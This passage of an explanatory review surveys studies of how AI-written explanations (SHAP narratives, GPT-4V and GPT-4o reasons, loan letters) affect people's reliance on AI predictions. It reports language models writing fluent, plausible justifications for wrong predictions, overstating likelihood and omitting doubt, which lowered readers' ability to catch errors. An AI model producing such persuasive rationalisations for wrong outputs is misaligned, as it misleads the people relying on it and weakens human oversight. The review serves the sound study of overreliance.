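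2. The model forecasts low consumption, since low weeks tend to follow low weeks.
3. SHAP attributes the low forecast to the low recent figures, which is correct.
4. The narrator writes that low recent consumption brought the forecast down, which is also correct.
5. The reader sees a forecast and a reason that fit together.

Each step is faithful to the one before, so the text contains no sign that the first figure was wrong. The SHAP values don't either, because a model built from decision trees, like this one, treats every value below its lowest threshold alike. A reading of 5 kWh would have produced the same forecast and SHAP values as a reading of 51 kWh.

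The stand-in readers caught 30 percent of corrupted cases without the narratives and 15 percent with them. The narratives also slightly raised the share of normal forecasts that the readers accepted, so they made the readers more willing to call any forecast reliable, corrupted or not. On corrupted cases with a narrative, the readers were also more confident when they were wrong (3.95) than when they were right (3.56).

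Most of the measurable drop came from DeepSeek-R1, which caught 55 percent of corrupted cases without a narrative and 29 percent with one. GPT-4o caught only 5 percent without a narrative and less than 1 percent with one.

The readers in this study were language models, so the results may not hold for people. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent text would reassure people even more, but someone who pays the household's electricity bill might see at once that 51 kWh is absurd for January. Only experiments with people can settle this. The study also covers only one household, and both language models are old by late 2026.

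### From a contribution to a cause

"The length of your loan raised our estimate of your risk" can correctly report a SHAP value, but no SHAP value supports the claim that a shorter loan would make the applicant more likely to repay. People with tight budgets may ask for long loans to keep the monthly payments down. If so, a shorter loan could make repayment harder for them, even if the model gave them a better score.

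*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) distinguishes explanations of the prediction algorithm alone from explanations that also account for how the features affect one another in the real world. The second kind requires knowledge of those causal relationships, which ordinary SHAP values do not include. An applicant who only wants approval mainly needs to know how the model responds to a change, while a school that wants to help a struggling student needs to know what is causing the trouble.

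Some current guidance on writing narratives encourages causal language. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, propose a "cause-effect rule", under which a narrative should identify the causes behind a prediction. The rule is reasonable as long as the causes are those of the model's output. Their measure of whether a text follows it is cruder:

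score = r / c²

Here c is the share of the text taken up by 19 causal expressions, such as "due to" and "as a result", and r reflects how quickly the text becomes predictable as it goes on. Lower scores are better, and doubling the share of causal expressions cuts the score to a quarter. The formula counts "due to" the same way in "the model refused your loan due to its length" and "you are likely to default due to its length". A developer who used the score to choose between prompts could end up with more sentences of both kinds.

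Even careful wording may not prevent the mistake, because readers can add the causal claim themselves. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise a friend called Tom who wanted a higher salary. One group learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. Another group also read explanations, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had rented a penthouse apartment. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend each of nine steps, including getting a degree, buying an office plant and renting the penthouse.

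Compared with people who had not read the explanations, those who had recommended the steps more strongly but did not consider the factors significantly better predictors of salary. The explanations therefore seem to have changed beliefs about causes specifically, though none of them claimed that a penthouse raises pay. In a second experiment, a warning that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes weakened the effect. Tešić and Hahn wrote each explanation themselves as a single sentence. A fluent letter with a reason for each factor might have a stronger effect.

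### Putting probabilities into words

An exact copy of a number can also mislead. The German loan letter told the applicant that the lender had found a 70 percent likelihood of credit risk, which was the model's output. But Van den Bulck and colleagues trained the model with a standard technique that gives good and bad risks equal weight overall, although only about 30 percent of the applicants were bad risks. If the output is accurate for an evenly balanced population, multiplying its odds by the real odds of a bad risk gives a corrected figure:

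(0.70 / 0.30) × (0.30 / 0.70) = 1

Odds of 1 mean a probability of 50 percent. This correction is rough, because random forests distort probabilities in other ways. Still, an applicant would naturally take the letter to mean that seven in ten similar borrowers turn out to be bad risks, and the record does not support that.

Words for probability are even less precise. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, people use and interpret "possible" to mean probabilities anywhere from 17 to 89 percent. They also tend to take the same word to mean a higher probability when the outcome is more serious.

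Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how well language models put another model's predictions into words. They simulated a model that produces 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood or a cancer. Nine language models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the order of the phrases follows the order of the numbers, with a penalty for phrases that a model never uses.

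GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for certainty. The models used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" no matter how widely the estimates varied. Giving them the summary figures directly did not help, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues attribute the problem to word choice rather than arithmetic.

The low scores for certainty are partly due to how the test was designed. When the researchers measured uncertainty by the spread of the estimates instead of by a setting in their simulation, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. The test also penalized models for never using the description "completely uncertain", which would have been odd for any set of estimates, since even the most varied sets had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points.

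Compared with expert scales, all nine models chose phrases that overstated the likelihood, though GPT-5.4 did so only very slightly. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested the reverse task and found that language models take probability words to mean higher probabilities than people do. A narrator that interpreted words this way would reserve "likely" for higher probabilities than its readers expect, and so would understate risks. A designer therefore can't assume that the errors are always in the same direction.

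Language models also tend to leave out doubt altogether. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested them on answering questions and found that 75 percent of wrong answers expressed no doubt, compared with 89 percent of correct ones. A model explaining another system's decision has that system's figures to work from, but it may still leave out doubt.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a language model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was correct. People were less confident when the explanation began with "I am not sure" and more confident when it was longer. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a phrase about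 certainty.

When Steyvers and colleagues considered only cases where the phrase matched the model's calculated confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth. People's own answers to the questions did not improve, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to replace a wrong answer. A loan clerk who learned that a prediction was doubtful could at least ask for more documents. The study used older models that explained their own answers, but matching the phrase to the confidence should be easier when a separate system makes the decision. If that system produces a reliable probability, ordinary code can choose the phrase from a fixed table.

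### Can a narrator report anomalies and error ranges?

Designers could tell the narrator to point out unusual inputs and give an error range. Lukassen and colleagues did part of this in their prompt, where they asked for an explanation of how much confidence the forecast deserved and supplied figures for the forecasting model's past errors. In the published sample, GPT-4o explains a forecast of 175 kWh, says the reader can "reasonably trust" it, and suggests a margin of 25 kWh either way. The household used 208 kWh that week, 33 kWh more than the forecast.

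The figure of 25 was in the record, but it is a typical size for the model's errors, not a maximum. If the errors followed a bell curve, about a third would be larger than 25. The figure doesn't show how large the errors would be for corrupted inputs, because the researchers calculated it from normal weeks.

The narrators' prompt did not include the usual range of each input or an instruction to look for unusual ones. Lukassen and colleagues thought that language models might have detected the anomalies anyway from their general knowledge of winter heating, and leave open why the models did not. An instruction might not have been enough, though newer models may do better. The stand-in readers were instructed to consider whether the inputs looked unusual for the time of year, and without narratives they still missed 70 percent of the corrupted cases.

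*ContextualSHAP* (2025), a tool that adds written explanations to SHAP charts, uses a prompt that reminds ChatGPT it is explaining a statistical prediction, not a firm conclusion. The prompt also defines the model's average output and its prediction for the individual case, because ChatGPT had sometimes confused the two. Lukassen and colleagues list the tool among those whose developers evaluated only the quality of the text. That kind of evaluation does not show whether the reminder changes what readers believe.

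A more dependable approach is to have ordinary code compare each input with the training data and pass the narrator a warning, for instance that last week's reading is lower than any in that data. Lukassen and colleagues would rather show the warning separately, before the narrative, so that fluent prose cannot obscure it. A simple range check would still miss a figure that is normal in July but not in January. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes how to use the pattern of SHAP values across cases to detect input changes that affect many of them, such as those caused by a meter that stays faulty for months.

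Readers may also want to know why a prediction is uncertain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a study of automated fact-checking in which people found explanations of the model's uncertainty more helpful than a verdict with a number alone. A narrator could explain a loan model's uncertainty in the same way, but only if the record showed its source, such as training data with few loans of that size.

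## What people do with a decision that comes with a reason

People trusted automated advice too readily long before language models could write reasons for it. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. People don't check an automated system enough, so they act on its wrong advice or miss something it did not flag. Researchers measured this in flight simulators in the 1990s, with systems that gave instructions but no reasons. Later experiments compared what people did with and without written reasons.

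### Automation bias in the cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments in 1999. Students flew a simplified simulated aircraft, keeping it on course while watching a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid that announced problems and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but could fail, and that the gauges were always right.

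When the aid failed to announce a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid who faced the same problems. Missing a problem because the system is silent is an *error of omission*. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, the students did it anyway about 65 percent of the time. Acting on wrong advice is an *error of commission*. In both situations the correct information was on the screen.

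Trained pilots also made these errors. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. The engine's other instruments showed nothing unusual, yet all the pilots shut the engine down. Many later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed. The warning came without reasons, so the pilots seem to have supplied some themselves.

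Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010. They concluded that automation bias affects beginners and experts, and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent it. They explained the bias mainly in terms of attention. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, people who only had to watch an automated system noticed nearly all its failures. When they also had to steer and manage fuel, they noticed about a third of the failures if the system's reliability stayed constant and 82 percent if its reliability kept changing.

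Accountability can help, depending on what people have to answer for. In a study from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for other things, such as quick responses, did not have the same effect. A loan clerk whose manager counts the files finished each hour has a heavy workload and is accountable for speed rather than accuracy.

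Experiments on explanations have mostly studied errors of commission, because participants usually receive advice on every case. But people can also make errors of omission, as when a clerk reads a letter that mentions three factors and overlooks a fourth in the file. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) provides some evidence of how this could happen. The researchers tracked the eyes of people reviewing an AI system's recommendations for nurses' shifts. When the system explained its recommendations, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. They liked the explanations, but the explanations did not significantly change how often they accepted a recommendation or how confident they felt.

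### Why right and wrong advice need separate counts

Suppose a decider is right about 80 of 100 loan applications. One group of clerks sees only its decisions and follows 70 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. A second group also reads explanations and follows 80 percent of the right ones and 80 percent of the wrong ones. For a yes-or-no decision, a clerk who rejects wrong advice automatically ends up with the right answer, so:

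accuracy = a × R + (1 − a) × (1 − W)

Here a is the share of advice that is right, R is the share of right advice that people follow, and W is the share of wrong advice that they follow. For the two groups:

without explanations: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68

with explanations: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Both groups decide 68 percent of cases correctly, but the first group catches 12 of the decider's 20 errors and the second only four. A bank that measured accuracy alone would conclude that the explanations made no difference. If it measured how often clerks agreed with the decider, it would see a rise from 64 to 80 percent and might mistake this for well-placed trust.

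*Overreliance* is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and W measures it directly. An explanation helps people catch the decider's errors only if it lowers W. An explanation that raises W can still improve accuracy if R rises enough to offset the extra errors people accept.

People can accept an AI system's suggestions almost as often when they are wrong as when they are right. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants gave their own answer and then saw an AI system's suggestion, in some cases with a written explanation. People with no previous experience of AI switched to the suggestion 76.7 percent of the time when it was right and 73.3 percent of the time when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51.1 and 36.9 percent. The written explanations persuaded the inexperienced group more but hardly helped them tell good suggestions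 from bad ones.

### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest medical test of this question, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An image classifier made a prediction for each photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that ten predictions were right and two were wrong.

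Each participant saw the prediction in one of four forms. One group saw only the prediction and the classifier's confidence. Another also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the classifier, and a third saw similar photographs with the same label. The last group read an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images.

Without help, participants were right 69.7 percent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost with each form of help.

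| What participants saw | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With GPT-4V's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more a form of explanation helped people when the classifier was right, the more harm it did when the classifier was wrong. GPT-4V's text had the largest effect in both cases. It did more harm than the prediction alone, a statistically significant difference, but the four groups' overall results did not differ significantly.

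The last column depends on the ten-to-two mix of right and wrong predictions. If people reacted the same way at other levels of accuracy, the text would beat the bare prediction whenever the classifier was right more than about 58 percent of the time. Few organisations would deploy a worse classifier, so the text would probably give higher average accuracy in most deployments. But that average counts all errors equally, and a person who wrongly dismisses a melanoma may be harmed far more than one who sees a doctor about a harmless mole. The classifier mostly helped participants identify harmless moles, where their accuracy rose by 11 points. Since half the photographs showed melanomas, accuracy on those can have risen by only about one point.

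GPT-4V wrote its text after the classifier had made its prediction, apparently without a record of how the classifier had reached it. GPT-4V justified the prediction by picking out features in the photograph that fitted it. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V matched the mole's shape, color and border to the usual warning signs of melanoma. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V rarely made up such signs. It relied instead on features that were only partly present or hard to see, which an untrained person could hardly dispute.

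Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the classifier was right, the advantage of the text over heat maps and similar photographs was clearest among the explanations the dermatologists rated as low in quality. When the classifier was wrong, the text also made participants' confidence a worse guide to their accuracy.

*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, with the same numbers of participants. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department (Columbia DBMI), quotes Xu giving the two main results for lay people as about 13 and 21 percent, matching the earlier figures. Zewe adds in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found the explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

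Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have made GPT-4V sound more confident, and that a different model or prompt might have produced different results. GPT-4V is also old by late 2026. But a model that writes better explanations would not necessarily do less harm, since the harm in this study came from good arguments for wrong predictions.

### How much did expertise protect the physicians?

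Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task: naming the disease in each photograph, choosing freely from hundreds of possibilities and listing up to three. The classifier's suggestions raised the accuracy of their first choice from 11.5 percent to about 33 percent. Physicians who saw only the prediction improved the most, by about 26 percentage points, while those who read GPT-4V's explanations improved by about 18. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the study provides no evidence that the explanations helped physicians find the right diagnosis and only weak evidence that they hindered them.

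Wrong suggestions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whatever kind of explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise. A physician already has a diagnosis in mind and compares the explanation with it, while a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion.

The physicians' low starting accuracy makes this result less impressive than it sounds. Lay people began at 69.7 percent on a question with two possible answers, so they had many correct answers to lose, while the physicians began at 11.5 percent and had very few. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the classifier's wrong diagnosis would have shown the kind of deference that worried the researchers, but her accuracy would have stayed the same.

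Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of the task's difficulty. The students relied on the classifier more than the physicians did, which supports expertise as the explanation, though the measure of reliance is somewhat awkward. The researchers called participants *deferential* if they got every case wrong that the classifier got wrong. Each person saw only two or three such cases, and the task was hard enough that someone could get them all wrong without paying any attention to the classifier.

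Deferential people, as defined by the same measure, were worse at the task to begin with. Among lay people, they scored 65.8 percent before seeing any advice, compared with 72.5 percent for the rest. Less able people plausibly lean more on advice, but the definition may also account for part of the gap, because anyone who could not judge the two misleading photographs would probably both score lower at the start and count as deferential at the end.

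The text did help physicians know when they were right, even in cases where the classifier was wrong. Among those who read it, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Without AI it was 0.08. In a clinic this could matter as much as a few points of accuracy, because a physician who recognizes her own doubt can refer the patient to a dermatologist. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the language model and therefore thought harder about what it wrote.

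The timing of the advice also affected physicians. In each study, half the participants answered before seeing the classifier's answer, and the other half saw it first. Those who saw it first later reconsidered each case with the advice hidden. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy. But among physicians who read GPT-4V's text, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first, the largest rise for any of the four forms. Among lay people, the share rose by about eight points on average, which was not significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants.

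The first version of the study concluded that seeing the advice first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the classifier was wrong. The results better support the more cautious claim in the journal version's abstract (which appears in Stanford's *All Publications* list) that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", meaning that people stay too close to the first answer they see.

### Reasons for rejecting a proposal

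A laboratory can often confirm the right answer for a medical image, but many organisations use AI for judgments that are much less clear, such as which job applicants to interview or which projects to fund. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of one such judgment, conducted with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. In the study, 228 people screened 48 entries to a global health competition. According to a UMass seminar notice, 72 of them were experts and 156 were community screeners.

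Lane and colleagues compared three groups of screeners who decided whether to pass or reject entries. One group worked alone, another saw a recommendation from GPT-4, and the third saw the recommendation with written reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, screeners who had AI were 19 percent more likely to agree with its recommendation than those who worked alone, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding reasons increased this agreement but did not improve the decisions. Screeners followed the explanations that were most persuasive and most consistent across the judging criteria. The researchers think screeners treated a coherent story as a sign of a correct recommendation.

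In 2025 Lane and colleagues reported that both groups with AI did better than the people working alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version of the study as finding that bare recommendations improved decisions and explained ones did not. The researchers now say that explanations reduced *productive overrides*, which are cases where a person correctly rejects a wrong recommendation, because people read the text instead of checking the entry themselves. This raises W in the formula for accuracy.

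The explanations reduced overrides mostly when the system recommended rejection. Screeners who read reasons for rejection went along with them too often, and turned down more entries that a panel of experts would have passed. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the newer version, the explanations also reduced the opposite error of passing entries that the panel would have rejected. Whether this is a good trade depends on whether entries are reviewed again. In a first round of screening, more judges will see a weak entry that gets through, but nobody will look again at a good one that a screener has turned down.

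If loan clerks reacted the same way, written reasons would make wrongful refusals harder to overturn, hurting the people who most need a careful second look. The comparison is limited, though, because the benchmark, according to Okoone, was the judgment of four experts, and experts often disagree about early ideas. Rejecting an unusual proposal against the panel's view counts as an error here even if the project would have failed.

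### Does more persuasive writing persuade more?

Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether more forcefully written explanations do more harm. Each of the 320 participants judged 20 cases, either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70 percent of the time. Some saw only these, while the others also read GPT-4o's reasons in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

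Accuracy was much the same in all four groups. People who read neutral explanations followed the predictions significantly more often than people who read none. The mildly persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect, and the increase tapered off with the extreme style, perhaps because the exaggerated language deterred people. Neutral wording therefore doesn't prevent explanations from swaying people, and it is the style a bank would most likely choose.

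Marusich and colleagues then looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only the prediction followed right ones noticeably more often than wrong ones. With explanations, people followed both kinds more often, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, so they became less discerning. The researchers had not planned this part of the analysis in advance, and it needs confirmation.

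If the advice is right 70 percent of the time, following both right and wrong predictions ten points more often should add seven points to accuracy and subtract three, so greater reliance alone should produce a small overall gain. Either people's reliance on wrong predictions grew considerably more than their reliance on right ones, or there was a gain of a few points that an experiment of this size could have missed. In both cases, the reasons failed to help people see when the advice was bad, which is what they are supposed to do.

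The more persuasive styles had other drawbacks. People took longer to decide after reading the extreme version, even though timing started only once the whole text was on the screen. About 23 percent of those who read either persuasive style were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with about 31 percent of those who read neutral reasons or none, but this difference was not statistically significant.

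### Empty reasons and invented ones

Text can have some of these effects even when it contains no information. In the classic demonstration, from 1978, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had people ask strangers at a photocopier if they could go first. When the request was to copy five pages, 60 percent of the strangers agreed if they were given no reason, 94 percent if the person said they were in a rush, and 93 percent if the person said they had to make copies, which is true of anyone at a photocopier.

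The empty reason no longer helped when the favor was larger. With 20 pages, 24 percent agreed whether they heard no reason or the empty one, and 42 percent agreed when they heard the real one. The usual interpretation is that people respond to the form of an explanation when little is at stake and to its content when more is. The percentages are rough because the 120 people were spread over six versions of the request.

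*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Eiband and colleagues in which *placebic explanations*, which give no information, affected people's trust in a system about as much as real ones. Spillner and colleagues went further and invented reasons. They asked 80 people to guess from the lyrics and 20 seconds of music whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last in the contest. Participants then saw predictions presented as coming from an AI system and could change their answers. There was no such system, and the researchers generated the predictions from each participant's own answers so that exactly half were right.

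Half the participants also read a reason for each prediction. The researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and told ChatGPT that it had influenced the prediction most, and ChatGPT then explained why. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that a line about having thought it was too late showed determination that would appeal to many people. It also praised the singer's delivery, although the system making the predictions had only the lyrics and a few facts about the song.

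People who read these *bogus explanations*, as Spillner and colleagues call them, were less likely to follow the system and more critical of its performance, yet they reported trusting it more. Reported trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

Even so, the experiment doesn't show that readers can see through invented reasons. By chance, the group that read them had done better on its own (70 percent against 63), so it had less cause to change its answers. Only 31 of the 80 participants filled in the questionnaire about trust. It is also easier to be skeptical about songs, because people have strong opinions about them and can hear the music for themselves. A person judging a photograph of a mole or a stranger's loan application has much less basis for doubting the explanation.

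### When explanations help

The most favorable result for language models comes from logic problems. Cohen, Feng and Bloch ran three experiments with two kinds of task and described a "persuasion paradox", in which fluent explanations make people more confident and lead them to rely more on the AI without reliably making them more accurate. In visual puzzles, where people had to find the missing piece of a pattern, explanations raised confidence, but people were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's answer. The explanations also made it much harder for people to recover from the AI's mistakes.

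The result was the opposite with logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Language models' explanations produced the highest accuracy and the best recovery from errors, ahead of both human experts' explanations and a display of how probable the AI's answer was.

A likely reason for the difference is that readers can check an argument about a written question against the question itself and see whether it misuses a premise. A verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to check, and doing so carefully may take as much work as solving the puzzle.

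*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes five studies with a total of 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier reading comprehension experiment in which checking the AI's work using its summary and explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage, so people accepted the AI's decision.

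A loan letter therefore gives a clerk little help with the most important question, whether the applicant is a bad risk. She can quickly check the facts it quotes, but she would still have to assess the whole file to judge the risk.

Experts have also benefited from explanations in their own terms. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9 percent with an AI system's predictions alone and 82.7 percent when the system also explained them. The score gives equal weight to finding melanomas and to recognizing harmless marks. The improvement was statistically significant but not universal, with 34 dermatologists doing better, 20 worse and 22 the same. Physicians in the study by Xu and colleagues saw no such gain in accuracy from GPT-4V's text, but they were not skin specialists and the two systems' explanations were very different,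 so the results don't conflict.

Readers have good reasons to prefer prose. Martens and colleagues found that far more people could identify why a model had given a credit rating after reading a story than after seeing a plot of SHAP values. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs that understanding, whether or not it makes them a better judge of creditworthiness. The stories did not change how often people agreed with the model, as Marusich and colleagues point out, so an explanation can inform people without pushing them towards the system's answer.

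Some people would rather not have the explanation. Harvard Business School describes an experiment by Alex Chan in which participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender. They were glad to use an AI system's predictions, but when their pay conflicted with fairness, they avoided explanations that might have revealed how the predictions treated different people. Even an accurate explanation of a biased decision can't protect the people affected if the person in charge chooses not to read it.

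### Experiments with a real decision record

Most of the evidence so far is about explanations written without a real decision record. The table shows where the explanations in the main experiments came from.

| Experiment | What made the prediction | Source of the explanation | Real decision record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, language-model group | Image classifier | GPT-4V's reading of the photograph, to fit the prediction | Apparently none |
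| Lane and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4's own reasons | No |
| Marusich and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's own reasons | No |
| Spillner and colleagues | Nothing, since the researchers simulated the system | ChatGPT, from a random line of lyrics | No |
| Martens and colleagues | Trained classifier | GPT-4, from SHAP values | Yes |
| He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* | Trained loan model | Several analyses of the model, some put into words by GPT-4 | Yes |

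Record-based narration can have these problems too, because people react to what they read and cannot tell from the text alone whether it is based on a record. Lukassen and colleagues gave their narrators genuine SHAP values, and the language models acting as readers still caught fewer corrupted forecasts. The experiment by He and colleagues is more informative on this point because people made the decisions.

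He and colleagues asked 306 people to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, using 11 facts such as income, loan amount and credit history. They then saw the prediction of a model that was right about seven of the ten, and could change their minds. One group saw only the prediction. The others could also find out which facts had mattered most, how a given fact affected predictions in general, the smallest change that would reverse the decision, and the path through a decision tree that led to it. They could also alter the application and get a new prediction.

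Some participants used a dashboard with a tab for each kind of analysis. Others chose from prepared questions in a chat window, and one version of the chat steered them back to the facts they had relied on in their own first decision. The last group could type any question to a GPT-4 system, which ran the appropriate analysis and wrote up the result.

The chat versions gave people a somewhat better understanding of the model than the dashboard did, and more trust in it. Both the dashboard and the chat versions led to clear overreliance, more so with the GPT-4 version. People using the GPT-4 version spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for those using the dashboard and 22 for those who had no explanations.

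The published averages show that people barely distinguished between right and wrong predictions. Across all the groups, final decisions agreed with the model 84.7 percent of the time and were correct 64.5 percent of the time. Since the model was right 70 percent of the time, these figures imply that people followed about 85 percent of its right predictions and about 84 percent of its wrong ones. They would have been correct 70 percent of the time if they had accepted every prediction. When they overruled the model, they were wrong about two times in three.

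These averages include people who saw no explanations, so they do not measure the explanations' effect. They do show how much room there was for improvement, and that several accurate analyses of the model were not enough to produce it. He and colleagues suspect an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people who have explored a system's reasons believe they understand it better than they do.

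A simpler difficulty may also be that the participants knew too little to challenge the model. Learning that a low income drove a prediction tells a reader how the model works, but to reject the prediction, she needs a reason to think that income is misleading in this case. The participants had only the same 11 facts as the model, and most had no background in machine learning. A loan officer who has met the applicant, or who knows that a seasonal worker's income looks low in winter, could get more out of the same explanation.

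## Presenting explanations so that readers catch errors

Researchers have tested several interface changes that might prompt readers to check an explanation against what they already know. A change is useful if it leads people to follow less of the wrong advice while still following nearly as much of the right advice.

### Arguments for and against the answer

Most explanations give only reasons to accept the answer they accompany. A *two-sided explanation* also gives reasons to reject it, so the reader can weigh both sides. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested two-sided explanations with 125 high school graduates. Each participant judged a language model's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve, and half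 the answers were wrong. The table shows how often participants accepted the answers.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

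Palod and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Showing the full reasoning, the text the model produced while working on the problem, led to an equally wide gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers. The summaries also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers was lowest with two-sided explanations, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The drop from 54 to 47 percent amounts to about seven judgments and could easily be due to chance.

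Acceptance of correct answers was about six points lower with two-sided arguments than with one-sided ones. Readers also rated two-sided arguments helpful for understanding the answer less often, 72 percent of the time compared with 83 percent for one-sided arguments. A company that chose between the two by customer ratings would therefore pick one-sided arguments, which led people to accept more wrong answers.

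An earlier experiment also found that two-sided explanations reduce overreliance. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked 80 online workers to check factual claims. With one-sided explanations, people worked faster than with a search engine and were about as accurate, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Two-sided explanations reduced this overreliance, but people were not significantly more accurate with them than with search results. Search results and explanations together were no better than search results alone.

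A system could also show opposing arguments only to readers who need them. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) gave people supporting explanations when their trust was low and counterarguments when it was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 percent in tests with lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. To copy this, a bank would need a way to tell how much each clerk trusted the system at that moment.

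Giving readers more explanation does not have the same effect as giving them the opposing argument. In *Who's the Author?*, Bao, Baumler and colleagues had 95 people use an AI system to help identify who wrote each text. People who saw two types of explanation together relied more on the system when it was wrong.

### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of alternatives

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared three ways of presenting GPT-4's diagnoses to doctors. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without help. The others saw one diagnosis with little or no explanation, one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each. Doctors often consider several possible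 diagnoses before settling on one, so the list might be expected to keep them from accepting the first suggestion.

Radiologists were most likely to adopt a wrong diagnosis from GPT-4 when it gave them a list of five options. They adopted a wrong first suggestion from the list 63 percent of the time when the accompanying explanation was accurate and 80 percent when it was not. They adopted wrong diagnoses 30 percent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25 to 31 percent with little or no explanation. When GPT-4 was right, they followed it 75 to 88 percent of the time with the list, 81 to 90 percent with little explanation, and 91 to 94 percent with step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that five named options look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others.

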